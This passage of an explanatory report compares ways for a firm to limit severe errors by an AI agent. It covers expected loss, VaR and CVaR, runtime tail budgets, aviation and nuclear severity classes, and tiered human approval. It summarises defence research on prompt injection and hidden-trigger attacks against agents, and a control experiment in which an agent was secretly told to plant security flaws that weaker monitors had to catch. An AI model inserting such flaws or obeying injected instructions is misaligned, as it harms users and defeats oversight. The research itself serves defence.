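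The effect of such a narrow scale on reviews is easy to see with the hypothetical agent, if routine errors get a weight of 0.25, correctable outside errors 0.5 and irreversible errors 1:

| Class of action | Chance of error | Weight | Weighted errors prevented per review | Actual loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 3% | 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.03 |
| Correctable outside actions | 2% | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.4 |
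| Irreversible actions | 0.5% | 1 | 0.0050 | 25 |

Under these weights, irreversible actions are still reviewed last, as they are when every error counts equally. A firm that can do 1,000 reviews a day would check all the correctable outside actions and 80 routine edits, and would still lose about 2,268 units a day instead of 270. Irreversible actions would come first only if an irreversible error had more than eight times the weight of a routine one. Rabanser and colleagues designed their weights to compare agents, and a firm shouldn't reuse them to direct its reviewers.

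An average can hide a critical failure even when errors are weighted on a wide scale. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that for any weighted average, one system can outscore another while doing worse on the item that matters most. Suppose a program reads 20 fields from each invoice, and the bank account number has a weight of 5 while the other fields each have a weight of 1. A program that always gets the account number wrong but reads every other field correctly scores 79%, which beats a program that reads each field correctly 75% of the time. If the account number had a weight of 1,000, the first program would score under 2%. A realistic weight therefore removes most of the problem, but never all of it. The paper recommends a separate maximum error rate for each critical field.

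### Losses with no agreed price

Some harms are hard to express in the same unit as a wrong invoice. Engineers often convert injuries and ecological damage into money, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes, but Kaplan and Garrick also allow an analyst to keep different kinds of damage, such as loss of life and property damage, separate.

Defenders of weighting reply that any choice about what to review implicitly puts a price on errors. Suppose a firm can spend an hour of review checking either 60 payments, which would prevent 1,500 units of loss, or 60 letters containing medical records, each with a 1% chance of going to the wrong person. Checking the letters would prevent 0.6 disclosures on average. If the firm checks the payments, it is acting as if a disclosure costs less than 2,500 units.

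This is a good reason to state the price openly, but it doesn't settle what the price should be. The firm sets the price, though the patients would bear most of the harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends using money only where evidence supports the estimate, and otherwise reporting severity classes and how often each occurs. That is more honest, but it doesn't determine how to divide an hour between payments and letters.

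### Loss estimates wrong by a factor of ten

Firms have little experience of rare errors, so their loss estimates could easily be ten times too high or too low. This would hardly matter for the hypothetical agent. If the firm estimated the loss from an irreversible error at 500 units instead of 5,000, reviewing an irreversible action would still appear to prevent 2.5 units of loss, well above the 0.4 for a correctable action.

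Mistakes in estimating losses do more harm when the firm has to choose which actions to review within a class. Suppose it can review only 40 of the 80 irreversible actions, half of which are payments and half messages to customers. Reviewing a payment prevents 45 units of loss on average, and reviewing a message prevents 5. If the firm underestimates payment losses tenfold, reviewing a payment will seem to prevent only 4.5 units, so the reviewers will check the messages and prevent 200 units a day instead of 1,800.

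Alves and colleagues varied their cost ratio 25-fold, but they retrained the system each time, so their results don't show how it performs with the wrong costs. Wrong probabilities are also a problem. In one set of simulations by Shah and colleagues, when the model's probability estimates were off by about as much as mistaking a 50% chance for 73%, review looked valuable in about half of the cases where it had no value.

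The defenders' best answer is that a plain count of errors also estimates losses, because it assigns every error a loss of 1. For this agent's irreversible actions, that estimate is wrong by a factor of 5,000. A firm can also recalculate its ranking with each loss ten times higher and ten times lower, and add reviews where the order changes.

### Ruinous losses

Ruin is harder to handle with this approach, because the result depends on a probability that the firm can't check. In the bankruptcy example, if the chance of ruin per action were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would fall from 4,000 units a day to 400, and the agent would be worth running. A year without a bankruptcy would hardly help the firm tell which figure is right, because the chance of such a year is 75% at the higher risk and 97% at the lower.

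Some people would also reject the calculation itself because they think no benefit justifies any chance of certain outcomes. That view violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which requires that a small enough chance of even the worst outcome be worth taking for some gain. Defenders of the condition point out that a firm that accepted no risk of bankruptcy could never open. Kaplan and Garrick likewise hold that safeguards can make a risk small but never zero.

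Kaplan and Garrick also addressed the concern that a list of scenarios omits those nobody has thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. That evidence is informative for nuclear plants, where analysts can pool many years of operation at similar plants. An agent whose developer replaces the model every few months has a much shorter record, and a new model may fail in ways that the old one did not.

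## The case for constraining the worst outcomes

Minimising expected loss can lead a firm to accept the risk of a disaster if the disaster is rare enough, and the firm may not know how rare it is. Supporters of a tail constraint want the firm to limit the worst outcomes first, then choose the option with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the limit. The limit often raises the average loss a little, and they think the firm should accept that increase.

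### What a limit costs

In the first version of the hypothetical agent, irreversible actions were already the best ones to review by expected loss, so a limit on severe errors would have led to much the same plan. Now suppose the chance of error per irreversible action falls from 0.5% to 0.005%. Everything else stays the same, and the firm can do 920 perfect reviews a day.

Reviewing a correctable outside action still prevents 0.40 units of loss on average, while reviewing an irreversible action now prevents only 0.25 (0.005% × 5,000). A firm that minimises expected loss will therefore review all 920 correctable outside actions and none of the 80 irreversible ones.

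| Where the 920 reviews go | Expected loss per day | Irreversible errors per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 920 outside actions | 290 | 1.46 | 77% |
| 840 outside actions and 80 irreversible ones | 302 | 0 | 0% |

Ruling out irreversible errors adds a net loss of 12 units a day, or 4,380 a year. Each year the firm avoids 1.46 severe errors, which would have caused a loss of 7,300 units, but it lets through 584 errors in outside actions, which cause a loss of 11,680.

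The two plans break even if a severe error costs 8,000 units. A defender of weighting would therefore tell a firm that prefers the second plan to raise its loss estimate to at least 8,000 and drop the limit. But the firm may be sure that a severe error is unacceptable without knowing whether one costs 5,000 units or 50,000.

The limit also protects the firm if its probability estimates are wrong. If the true chance of error were 0.05%, ten times the estimate, the first plan would lose 470 units a day and the second would lose 302, a difference of 168. If irreversible errors never happened, the second plan would lose only 32 units a day more than the first.

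Limits can require a firm to give up too much, though. If each irreversible action took ten times as long to review, checking all 80 would take as much time as 800 ordinary reviews, and the loss from the limit would rise from 12 units a day to 300, or 80,000 units for each severe error prevented. A firm can't judge from the limit alone whether that is too much, so a sensible firm will calculate the loss before it commits to one.

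### Four ways to limit a tail

The simplest tail limit is a chance constraint, which caps the probability that the loss exceeds a set amount:

probability(loss > limit) ≤ δ

Value at risk (VaR) expresses this idea as an amount of loss. VaR at confidence level α is the smallest amount that the loss has a probability of at least α of not exceeding. If a firm's daily VaR at 95% is 10,000, it loses more than 10,000 on at most one day in 20. Capping that VaR at 10,000 is the same as imposing a chance constraint with a limit of 10,000 and δ = 5%.

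Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of cases, so it also reflects how large the losses in the tail are. In the first version of the agent, each irreversible action has a 0.5% chance of error. With no reviews, the agent makes two irreversible errors on 5.3% of days and three or more on 0.8% of days. The worst 5% of days therefore consist of all the days with three or more errors and most of the days with two. VaR at 95% is 10,000, and CVaR, the average loss over those worst days, is about 10,850.

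Splitting the two-error days this way needs some care because many days have exactly the same loss. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) assumes that losses vary continuously, so ties do not arise. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extends the definition to discrete losses.

Their first paper also made CVaR practical to use, with this formula:

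CVaR = the smallest value, over all cutoffs t, of: t + E[max(loss − t, 0)] / (1 − α)

Here t is a trial cutoff, and the second term is the average amount by which losses exceed it, divided by the probability of the tail. The irreversible actions in the second version of the agent have an expected loss of 20 units a day if nobody reviews them. At a 99% confidence level, a cutoff of 0 gives 0 + 20/0.01 = 2,000, while a cutoff of 1,000 gives 1,000 + 16/0.01 = 2,600. A cutoff of 0 gives the lowest total, so CVaR is 2,000. That cutoff is also the VaR, so a single calculation gives both figures. When losses depend on the firm's choices in a simple enough way, a computer can find the plan with the lowest CVaR by linear programming, a standard method for large planning problems.

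Spectral risk measures generalise CVaR. The analyst sorts the possible losses from smallest to largest and takes a weighted average, in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, show how the choice of weights produces the familiar measures:

| Measure | Weight on each part of the loss distribution |
|---|---|
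| Mean | Equal weight everywhere |
| VaR | All the weight on the single loss at level α |
| CVaR | No weight below α, equal weight above it |
| Exponential spectral measure | Weight that grows exponentially towards the largest losses |

VaR fits into the table but isn't strictly a spectral measure, because losses beyond level α get no weight at all.

### Why bank regulators moved away from VaR

Banks used VaR widely in the 1990s, and mathematicians soon found a flaw in it. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent:

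- If one plan loses at least as much as another in every possible case, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of 100 raises the risk by 100.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two plans together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR can violate the last of these, subadditivity. Suppose a firm runs three copies of the second agent independently and nobody reviews their irreversible actions. Each agent has about a 0.4% chance of a severe error on any day. That is below 1%, so each agent's daily VaR at 99% is 0. Together they have a 1.2% chance of at least one severe error, so their combined VaR is 5,000. If three teams each checked their own agent against a VaR limit, all three would report no risk, but the firm would be over the limit. CVaR doesn't have this problem. Each agent's CVaR is 2,000, and the three together have a CVaR of just over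 5,000, which is less than the sum of 6,000.

*Subadditivity re–examined* finds that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications in finance, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to switch to a more complicated measure. The exceptions tend to be assets whose price hardly moves for years and then jumps, such as a pegged currency that is suddenly devalued. An agent's irreversible errors look more like these exceptions, because the loss is zero on nearly every day and large on a few.

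Another objection to VaR, which applies to ordinary portfolios too, is that it ignores how far a loss exceeds the limit. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* describes a trader whose bank sets a VaR limit of 50,000 euros at 99%. Losses of 60,000 and 600,000 euros count equally as breaches. If the trader's bonus depends on this measure, the trader can profit from a strategy that earns a little on most days but has a slightly less than 1% chance of a huge loss.

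The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, replaced VaR with CVaR (also called expected shortfall) in its 2016 rules on market risk, mainly because VaR failed to capture the size of losses in the tail. It also changed the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. For losses that follow a bell curve, VaR at 99% and CVaR at 97.5% are almost equal, so the change mostly affects portfolios with heavier tails. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) surveys the large theory that grew out of the original four properties.

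### Different disasters with the same CVaR

CVaR has a serious weakness of its own when the worst event is very rare. Suppose an event causes a loss L with probability p, and otherwise there is no loss. If p is smaller than 1 − α, the event fills only part of the tail, and the rest of the tail consists of days without any loss. CVaR is then:

CVaR = p × L / (1 − α)

This is just the expected loss divided by a constant. At 99%, CVaR is 100 times the expected loss, so limiting it has exactly the same effect as limiting expected loss. An event that is ten times worse and ten times rarer gets the same score:

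| Loss from the event | Chance per day | Daily VaR at 99% | Daily CVaR at 99% | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 0 | 2,000 | 77% |
| 50,000 | 0.04% | 0 | 2,000 | 14% |
| 500,000 | 0.004% | 0 | 2,000 | 1.4% |

The first row describes the hypothetical agent. A firm with 100,000 units in the bank would survive the first two events and go bankrupt after the third, but a CVaR limit treats all three alike.

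A higher confidence level helps up to a point. At 99.9%, the CVaR is 5,000 for the first event and 20,000 for both the second and the third. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) suggests using several CVaR limits at different confidence levels to shape the whole distribution of losses. The same problem remains for any event too rare for the strictest level.

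VaR also depends on the period it covers. The agent's 99% VaR for irreversible actions is 0 over a day. Over a year it is 25,000, because about one year in 60 has five or more irreversible errors. A manager can therefore make an agent look safe by choosing a short period.

To limit catastrophes, a firm therefore needs a separate probability limit for each level of severity. For instance, it could cap the yearly chance of losing 50,000 units or more at 1%. It could then reject the second and third agents in the table and accept the first, if it can absorb an occasional loss of 5,000. Aviation regulators set limits of this kind for aircraft failures. Such limits are difficult to apply because the firm needs evidence about events it may never have seen.

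### A tail budget for a working agent

Most uses of CVaR choose a plan in advance, but an agent's risk changes as it works. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology have built a tail limit into the checks on a running agent. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the agent 20 points of risk to spend on a whole task. Their system, TAS, works as follows:

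1. The agent proposes an action, and TAS samples 200 outputs that the model might produce for it.
2. TAS gives each sample a cost. Fixed rules first sort the tool call into low, medium, high or critical risk, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, mainly by looking for words such as "read" or "delete" in its name. They multiply the points by 0.8 if the call only reads data and by 2.2 if it is irreversible, and add more for outside recipients and personal data. A language model then gives its own risk score, and TAS combines the two.
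3. TAS sorts the 200 costs and averages roughly the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest.
4. If this tail average is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and its cost comes off the budget. If it is above, TAS blocks the action, returns the agent to its previous state and lets it try something else. After about three failed retries, TAS gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

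Suppose an agent has used 15 of its 20 points, and its next action would use 1 point on average, with a tail average of 6. TAS would block that action, though it would have allowed it at the start of the task. Pan and colleagues use one budget for all the steps because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result.

TAS therefore limits a cumulative total and uses a tail average to check whether the next step fits within the limit. This doesn't guarantee that the total stays under 20, because a step with a tail average of 4 could still add 12 points when only 5 are left.

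Pan and colleagues tested TAS on three benchmarks against 11 other defences. One of the benchmarks, Agent Security Bench, measures how often an attacker gets the agent to do something harmful. In direct prompt injection, the attacker puts malicious instructions in the user's request. In indirect injection, the instructions arrive through a tool's output. In the third type of attack, a hidden trigger phrase sets off the harmful behaviour. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four models:

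| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Hidden trigger | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with TAS as without it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injected instructions, TAS cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4%, while the share of tasks completed stayed near 77%. With GuardAgent, another defence, the attack success rate was also 1.4%, but the agent completed only 50% of the tasks. Running an agent with TAS takes about 2.3 times as long as running it with no defence, mostly because of the sampling.

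These are good results for security, but an attack success rate is an average that ignores severity, so the benchmarks don't measure how large the remaining losses are.

In the comparison most relevant to tail limits, Pan and colleagues replaced the tail average with an ordinary average. Direct injection then succeeded 78.9% of the time across the four models, about as often as with no defence. This is weaker evidence for using the tail than it looks, because an ordinary average is never higher than the tail average of the same samples, which makes a budget of 20 a looser limit for it. With a smaller budget, the ordinary average would have blocked more attacks. A fair test would tighten its budget until both versions completed the same number of ordinary tasks.

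TAS weights the highest cost in the tail only about 5% more than the lowest, which makes it almost identical to CVaR. Yet when Pan and colleagues removed the weighting, the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-4o rose from 40.4% to 67.5%. Such a small change in weights seems unlikely to explain such a large effect.

Pan and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 36.7% for TAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and 43.3% for an agent with no defence, which can't raise false alarms because it blocks nothing. Both rates equal the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, so they mostly measure how capable the agent was. How often TAS blocks harmless actions remains unclear.

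TAS also depends on costs that its designers assigned by hand. The fixed rules give a tool called "delete file" a cost of 13.2 points whether the file is a scratch note or the only copy of a customer list, as long as the file contains no personal data that the rules recognise. The language model's score may separate the two cases, since it takes context into account. The scale may also be too narrow. The rules produce costs from 0.4 to about 121, which differ by a factor of roughly 300, while the losses in the hypothetical agent differ by a factor of 5,000.

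When the researchers scrambled 10% of the risk scores at random, attack success rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%. Averaging over many samples cancels out random mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the scorer gave every sample of a dangerous action a low risk score. Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. If an action goes badly wrong one time in 10,000, only about 2% of batches of 200 samples would contain a bad outcome.

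### Training models against the tail

Developers can also try to reduce tail risk during training. Safe RLHF limits a model's mean harm, but *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that a limit on the mean only weakly constrains the tail. If harm scores can't be negative and their mean is at most β, the average over the worst share ε of cases can be as high as β/ε. A mean limit of 25 would allow an average of 2,500 over the worst 1% of cases.

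Keswani and colleagues' method limits the tail average (CVaR) directly. It adjusts a penalty for harm as Safe RLHF does, but compares the limit with the CVaR of recent runs instead of their mean. They tested it on ten simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without exceeding a speed limit, and it had the lowest harm score of six methods on seven of them. They also proved that the error in the estimated CVaR is at most the typical error in the estimated loss distribution divided by √ε, where ε is the fraction of worst cases being averaged. For the worst 1% of cases, this bound allows an error ten times as large as the typical error in the distribution.

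Chittepu and colleagues apply a related idea to language models. They start from first-order stochastic dominance, which requires that the new model be no more likely than the old one to exceed any given level of severity. This would amount to a probability limit at every level, which CVaR lacks, but the limit is relative to the old model and does not establish whether that model was safe.

The constraint they use in training is weaker than that. It compares the two models' costs at each point of the distribution, adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount (10 in the experiments). If the new model's costs are 12 points lower over the bottom 90% of the distribution, the total is 10.8 and the model passes, even if its worst 10% of responses got worse. Chittepu and colleagues prove that their constraint lowers the chosen risk measure by the set amount, but only if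 no part of the distribution that counts towards that measure gets worse. If they put all the weight on the worst responses, the constraint limits a tail average relative to the old model's.

The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained with several sets of weights. With CVaR weights, 97% of its responses were safe according to the cost model used in training, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. Its tail cost was lower than Safe RLHF's but its mean cost was higher, so limiting the tail again involved a trade-off. The CVaR version also tended to be less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, a separate model judged it safer than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and less safe on 24.9%, a gap within the variation between training runs. A version with weights that rise gradually towards the worst responses did better and was judged safer on 30.4% of prompts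 and less safe on 20.7%.

How much weight the worst outcomes deserve depends on what people use the model for. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the operator choose a risk level for each use. For example, the operator could have it focus on the worst 5% of possible responses for medical advice and on a much larger share for creative writing. (They write α for the worst share of responses, so a smaller α means more caution, the reverse of this report's convention.) The model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. Building the risk level into the model's parameters worked more reliably than describing it in the prompt.

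This method improves a tail average but doesn't set a limit on it. Liu and colleagues also calculate the tail separately for each prompt and then average the results. If one prompt in a million always led to a disastrous response, it would hardly affect the score.

All three methods use a numerical measure of cost or reward for training. With language models, that number comes from another model trained on people's judgments of ordinary responses. If that model doesn't detect a type of severe harm, training to limit the worst outcomes won't reduce that harm.

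### Guaranteed rates of harm

Conformal methods adjust a system's level of caution after each outcome so that its error rate settles at or below a chosen target. This guarantee is mathematical and requires no assumptions about how losses are distributed. Overman and Bayati (2026) use one such method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* to control an agent that may be working against its overseers.

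The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. One of the options must be a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker AI models then scores all the options, and the system measures how far each option's scores differ from those of the fallback. It chooses the action with the highest value of:

usefulness − λ × difference from the fallback

λ is the level of caution. After a harmful outcome, the system raises λ by η × (1 − target), and after a safe one it lowers λ by η × target, where η sets the size of the steps. With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, one failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel out a failure. If λ gets high enough, the system always chooses the fallback.

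Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software bugs. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each, and in half the cases the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the fixes, each with only four random files from the project for context.

| Target for flawed fixes | Flawed fixes accepted | Bugs solved |
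|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets even though the reviewers were weaker than the agent and knew less about the code. At a 5% target, however, the agent solved half as many bugs as it did without oversight.

This method limits a rate. In the experiment, every flawed fix counts the same, so the result is really an average target with a proof attached. The proof also leaves room for some extra failures. Over any period, the number of harmful outcomes is at most:

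target × number of actions + a fixed number

The fixed number depends on the starting level of caution and the size of the steps. Ten extra failures would hardly matter among 10,000 file edits, but they would matter a great deal if each one paid every employee twice. Like an error budget, the system reacts only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend also monitoring individual actions.

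### Irreversibility budgets

Every method so far needs an estimate of harm or a record of failures. A firm could instead limit how many permanent changes an agent makes, whether or not they are mistakes. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes this for military agents. Each tool call gets an irreversibility score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1. When the mission's total reaches a limit the commander has set, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue.

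The proposal includes a hypothetical mission but no experiment. In the mission, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 points, and the group shares a budget of 25. Since the eight individual budgets add up to 40, the group can reach its limit before any single drone does. The budgets limit cumulative totals and are meant for cases in which many small, individually authorised steps lead to something nobody can undo.

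A firm could apply such a budget without knowing how often its agent makes mistakes. But the hypothetical agent's 80 irreversible actions a day, at 1 point each, would use up a 5-point budget 16 times a day, and a reviewer who sees that many pauses may start to approve them by habit. The cap of 1 point per action is also a problem, because wiping a customer database can't use more of the budget than sending a thank-you note. If the agent has any budget left, even the worst action can run before the pause. Sahoo would also have agents submit their planned tool calls in advance, with the budget each would use, so a commander could notice a dangerous step before the agent takes it.

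## The case for fixed limits on dangerous classes of action

An irreversibility budget allows even the worst action while some of the budget remains. Safety engineers instead sort possible failures by severity, set stricter requirements for the more severe classes, and make no exceptions for a system with a good average record. For an AI agent, this could mean requiring a person's approval for every payment and never letting the agent delete backups, however few mistakes it has made. A firm can set these limits before it knows how often the agent makes mistakes.

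### Severity classes in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers have worked this way for decades. The classes below come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), which explains how a manufacturer can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. Each limit is an order of magnitude and applies to a single type of failure.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
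|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Passengers in distress, possibly injured | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, so they set a limit of one severe accident per 10 million hours for all system failures combined. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

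For catastrophic failures, the FAA requires more than a low probability. Manufacturers must assume that any single part will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and no such failure may be catastrophic. A valve that fails once in 10 billion hours would meet the numerical limit, but if its failure alone could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer must change the design. The FAA also counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, as with two pumps on the same power supply. It allows some exceptions. Manufacturers may disregard a failure that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, though they may not use probabilities to argue for this. They also don't have to assume that a single failure coincides with extremely rare weather or operating conditions. Separate rules cover a few other dangers, such as an engine rotor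 that breaks apart.

A manufacturer also cannot lower a risk on paper by averaging it over the whole flight. Suppose a failure can happen only during landing, with a chance of 5 in a billion per landing, and flights last five hours on average. Averaged over the flight, the risk would be 1 in a billion per hour, which would meet the limit. The FAA has the manufacturer treat the landing as if it lasted one hour, so the risk is 5 in a billion per hour, which is too high. Averaging over all actions similarly understates the hypothetical agent's rate of irreversible errors, which make up 0.004% of all its actions but 0.5% of its irreversible ones.

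If past experience suggests that a catastrophic failure can happen, the FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability below 1 in a billion as sufficient evidence that it won't, even if the calculation is good.

### Safety limits in process plants and nuclear power

Chemical plants and factories use the international standard IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, such as a device that shuts a valve when a tank is too full. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on how often it fails when needed. For a system that has to act more often, or continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

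| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The instrument maker PR electronics prints both sets of bands on a reference poster. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the same figures for failures on demand, and the US Department of Energy gives them for the first three levels. Summaries often get the top level wrong. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, describe SIL 4 as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, but that figure is the band's lower limit.

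An engineer chooses the safety integrity level (SIL) by working back from a limit on harm. Suppose a tank overflows once every ten years, and one overflow in five kills one person. Without protection, the risk is 0.02 deaths a year. If the company's limit is 0.0001 deaths a year, the safety system may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2.

An alarm that alerts an operator would not be enough on its own. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly about one time in ten, and one time in 100 at best. But if the alarm and the automatic shut-off are independent, the company can count the risk reduction from both. If the operator fails one time in ten, the shut-off can fail up to one time in 20, so SIL 1 is enough.

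HSE also doesn't let a company claim that the ordinary control system that runs its plant from day to day fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the company's safety case needs a lower failure rate, HSE treats the control system as a safety system, and the standard's requirements apply to it.

A company could not simply convert an agent's error rate into a safety integrity level (SIL). The software company itemis explains that the numerical targets for each SIL cover random hardware failures. Mistakes in software or its specification are systematic, because the same conditions produce the same mistake each time. The standard addresses them with design and testing methods that get stricter as the level rises. Most of an agent's errors are closer to the systematic kind.

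According to *The 61508 Directors Hymn sheet* (2023), the 61508 Association's guide for company directors, the board, not the engineers, should choose the limit on harm. The guide cites the Chemical Industries Association, which recommends keeping an employee's risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year and regards 1 in 1,000 as the highest acceptable risk.

Under a similar rule, British regulators treat a worker's risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable whatever the benefits, and a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the employer must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which Ladkin (2008) describes as a requirement of English law. This means the employer must add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

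This rule helps a firm decide how much additional loss to accept in order to limit severe errors. Suppose the hypothetical agent gets only 0.005% of its irreversible actions wrong. Reviewing its irreversible actions prevents 20 units of loss a day, but the reviewers then miss errors in outside actions that cause 32 units of loss. The added loss is 1.6 times the loss prevented, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the firm should review the irreversible actions. If each review took ten times as long, the added loss would be 16 times the loss prevented, and the firm could reasonably decline to review them. A firm that minimised expected loss would decline in both cases.

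Nuclear engineers went further and set a limit on how often accidents of each size could happen. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, plotted possible reactor accidents by how often they might happen and how much radioactive iodine they would release. He drew a line to separate acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. The line required a release ten times larger to be about 30 times rarer, whereas a cap on expected harm would have required it to be only ten times rarer.

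That slope distinguishes between disasters that have the same CVaR. Suppose a firm accepts at most a 0.4% chance per day of losing 5,000 units. On Farmer's slope, it would accept at most about a 0.013% chance per day of losing 50,000 and a 0.0004% chance of losing 500,000. If the chances of the two larger losses were instead 0.04% and 0.004%, all three events would have the same expected loss and the same CVaR at 99%, but the two larger losses would exceed the firm's limits.

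Nuclear plants also rely on defence in depth. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects five levels of protection, as independent of each other as practicable, so that no single human mistake, organisational failing or technical fault can cause harm. The first level prevents faults, the next ones control faults and stop accidents, and the last limits harm outside the site.

Whether checks fail independently matters more than how many there are. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous event in ten, together they miss one in 1,000. But suppose all three need the same database, and it is unavailable for one event in 50. Together they will then miss about one in 48, and a fourth check that needed the same database would hardly help.

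### The Boeing 737 MAX

These rules depend on accurate classification. The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

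Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it with a procedure they already knew. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore didn't apply, and the allowed probability was 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic hazard. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the hazard in the same class.

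The assumption about pilots had some basis. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut power to the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. But a false sensor reading also set off several other warnings, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

Defenders of fixed limits can fairly say that the correct classification would have ruled out the design. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, it could not have let a single sensor trigger it, however reliable the sensor was. But the approach's weakest point is that the classification can depend on a prediction. Boeing wrongly predicted how people would react, so the strictest rules did not apply.

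After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document pilots' response times more clearly. The FAA now asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. It doesn't ask them to estimate the probability of crew error, because it doesn't consider such estimates feasible.

A firm with an agent can easily repeat Boeing's mistake, for example by classing a bulk change to customer records as correctable because someone would notice and reverse it. A safer test is to assume that nobody notices for a week and classify the action by the damage done by then. The firm should repeat the test whenever it gives the agent a new tool or wider access, because an action that was harmless in a test folder may do severe damage on the live system.

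### Approval by class

Cloud providers now offer class-based limits for agents. The three tiers below come from AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business. The hypothetical agent's actions fit them neatly:

| Tier | Actions in the tier | What happens | Hypothetical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The action runs | 9,000 routine edits a day |
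| Notify | Medium-risk | The action runs and the operator is aware of it | 920 correctable outside actions a day |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The action waits for a person | 80 irreversible actions a day |

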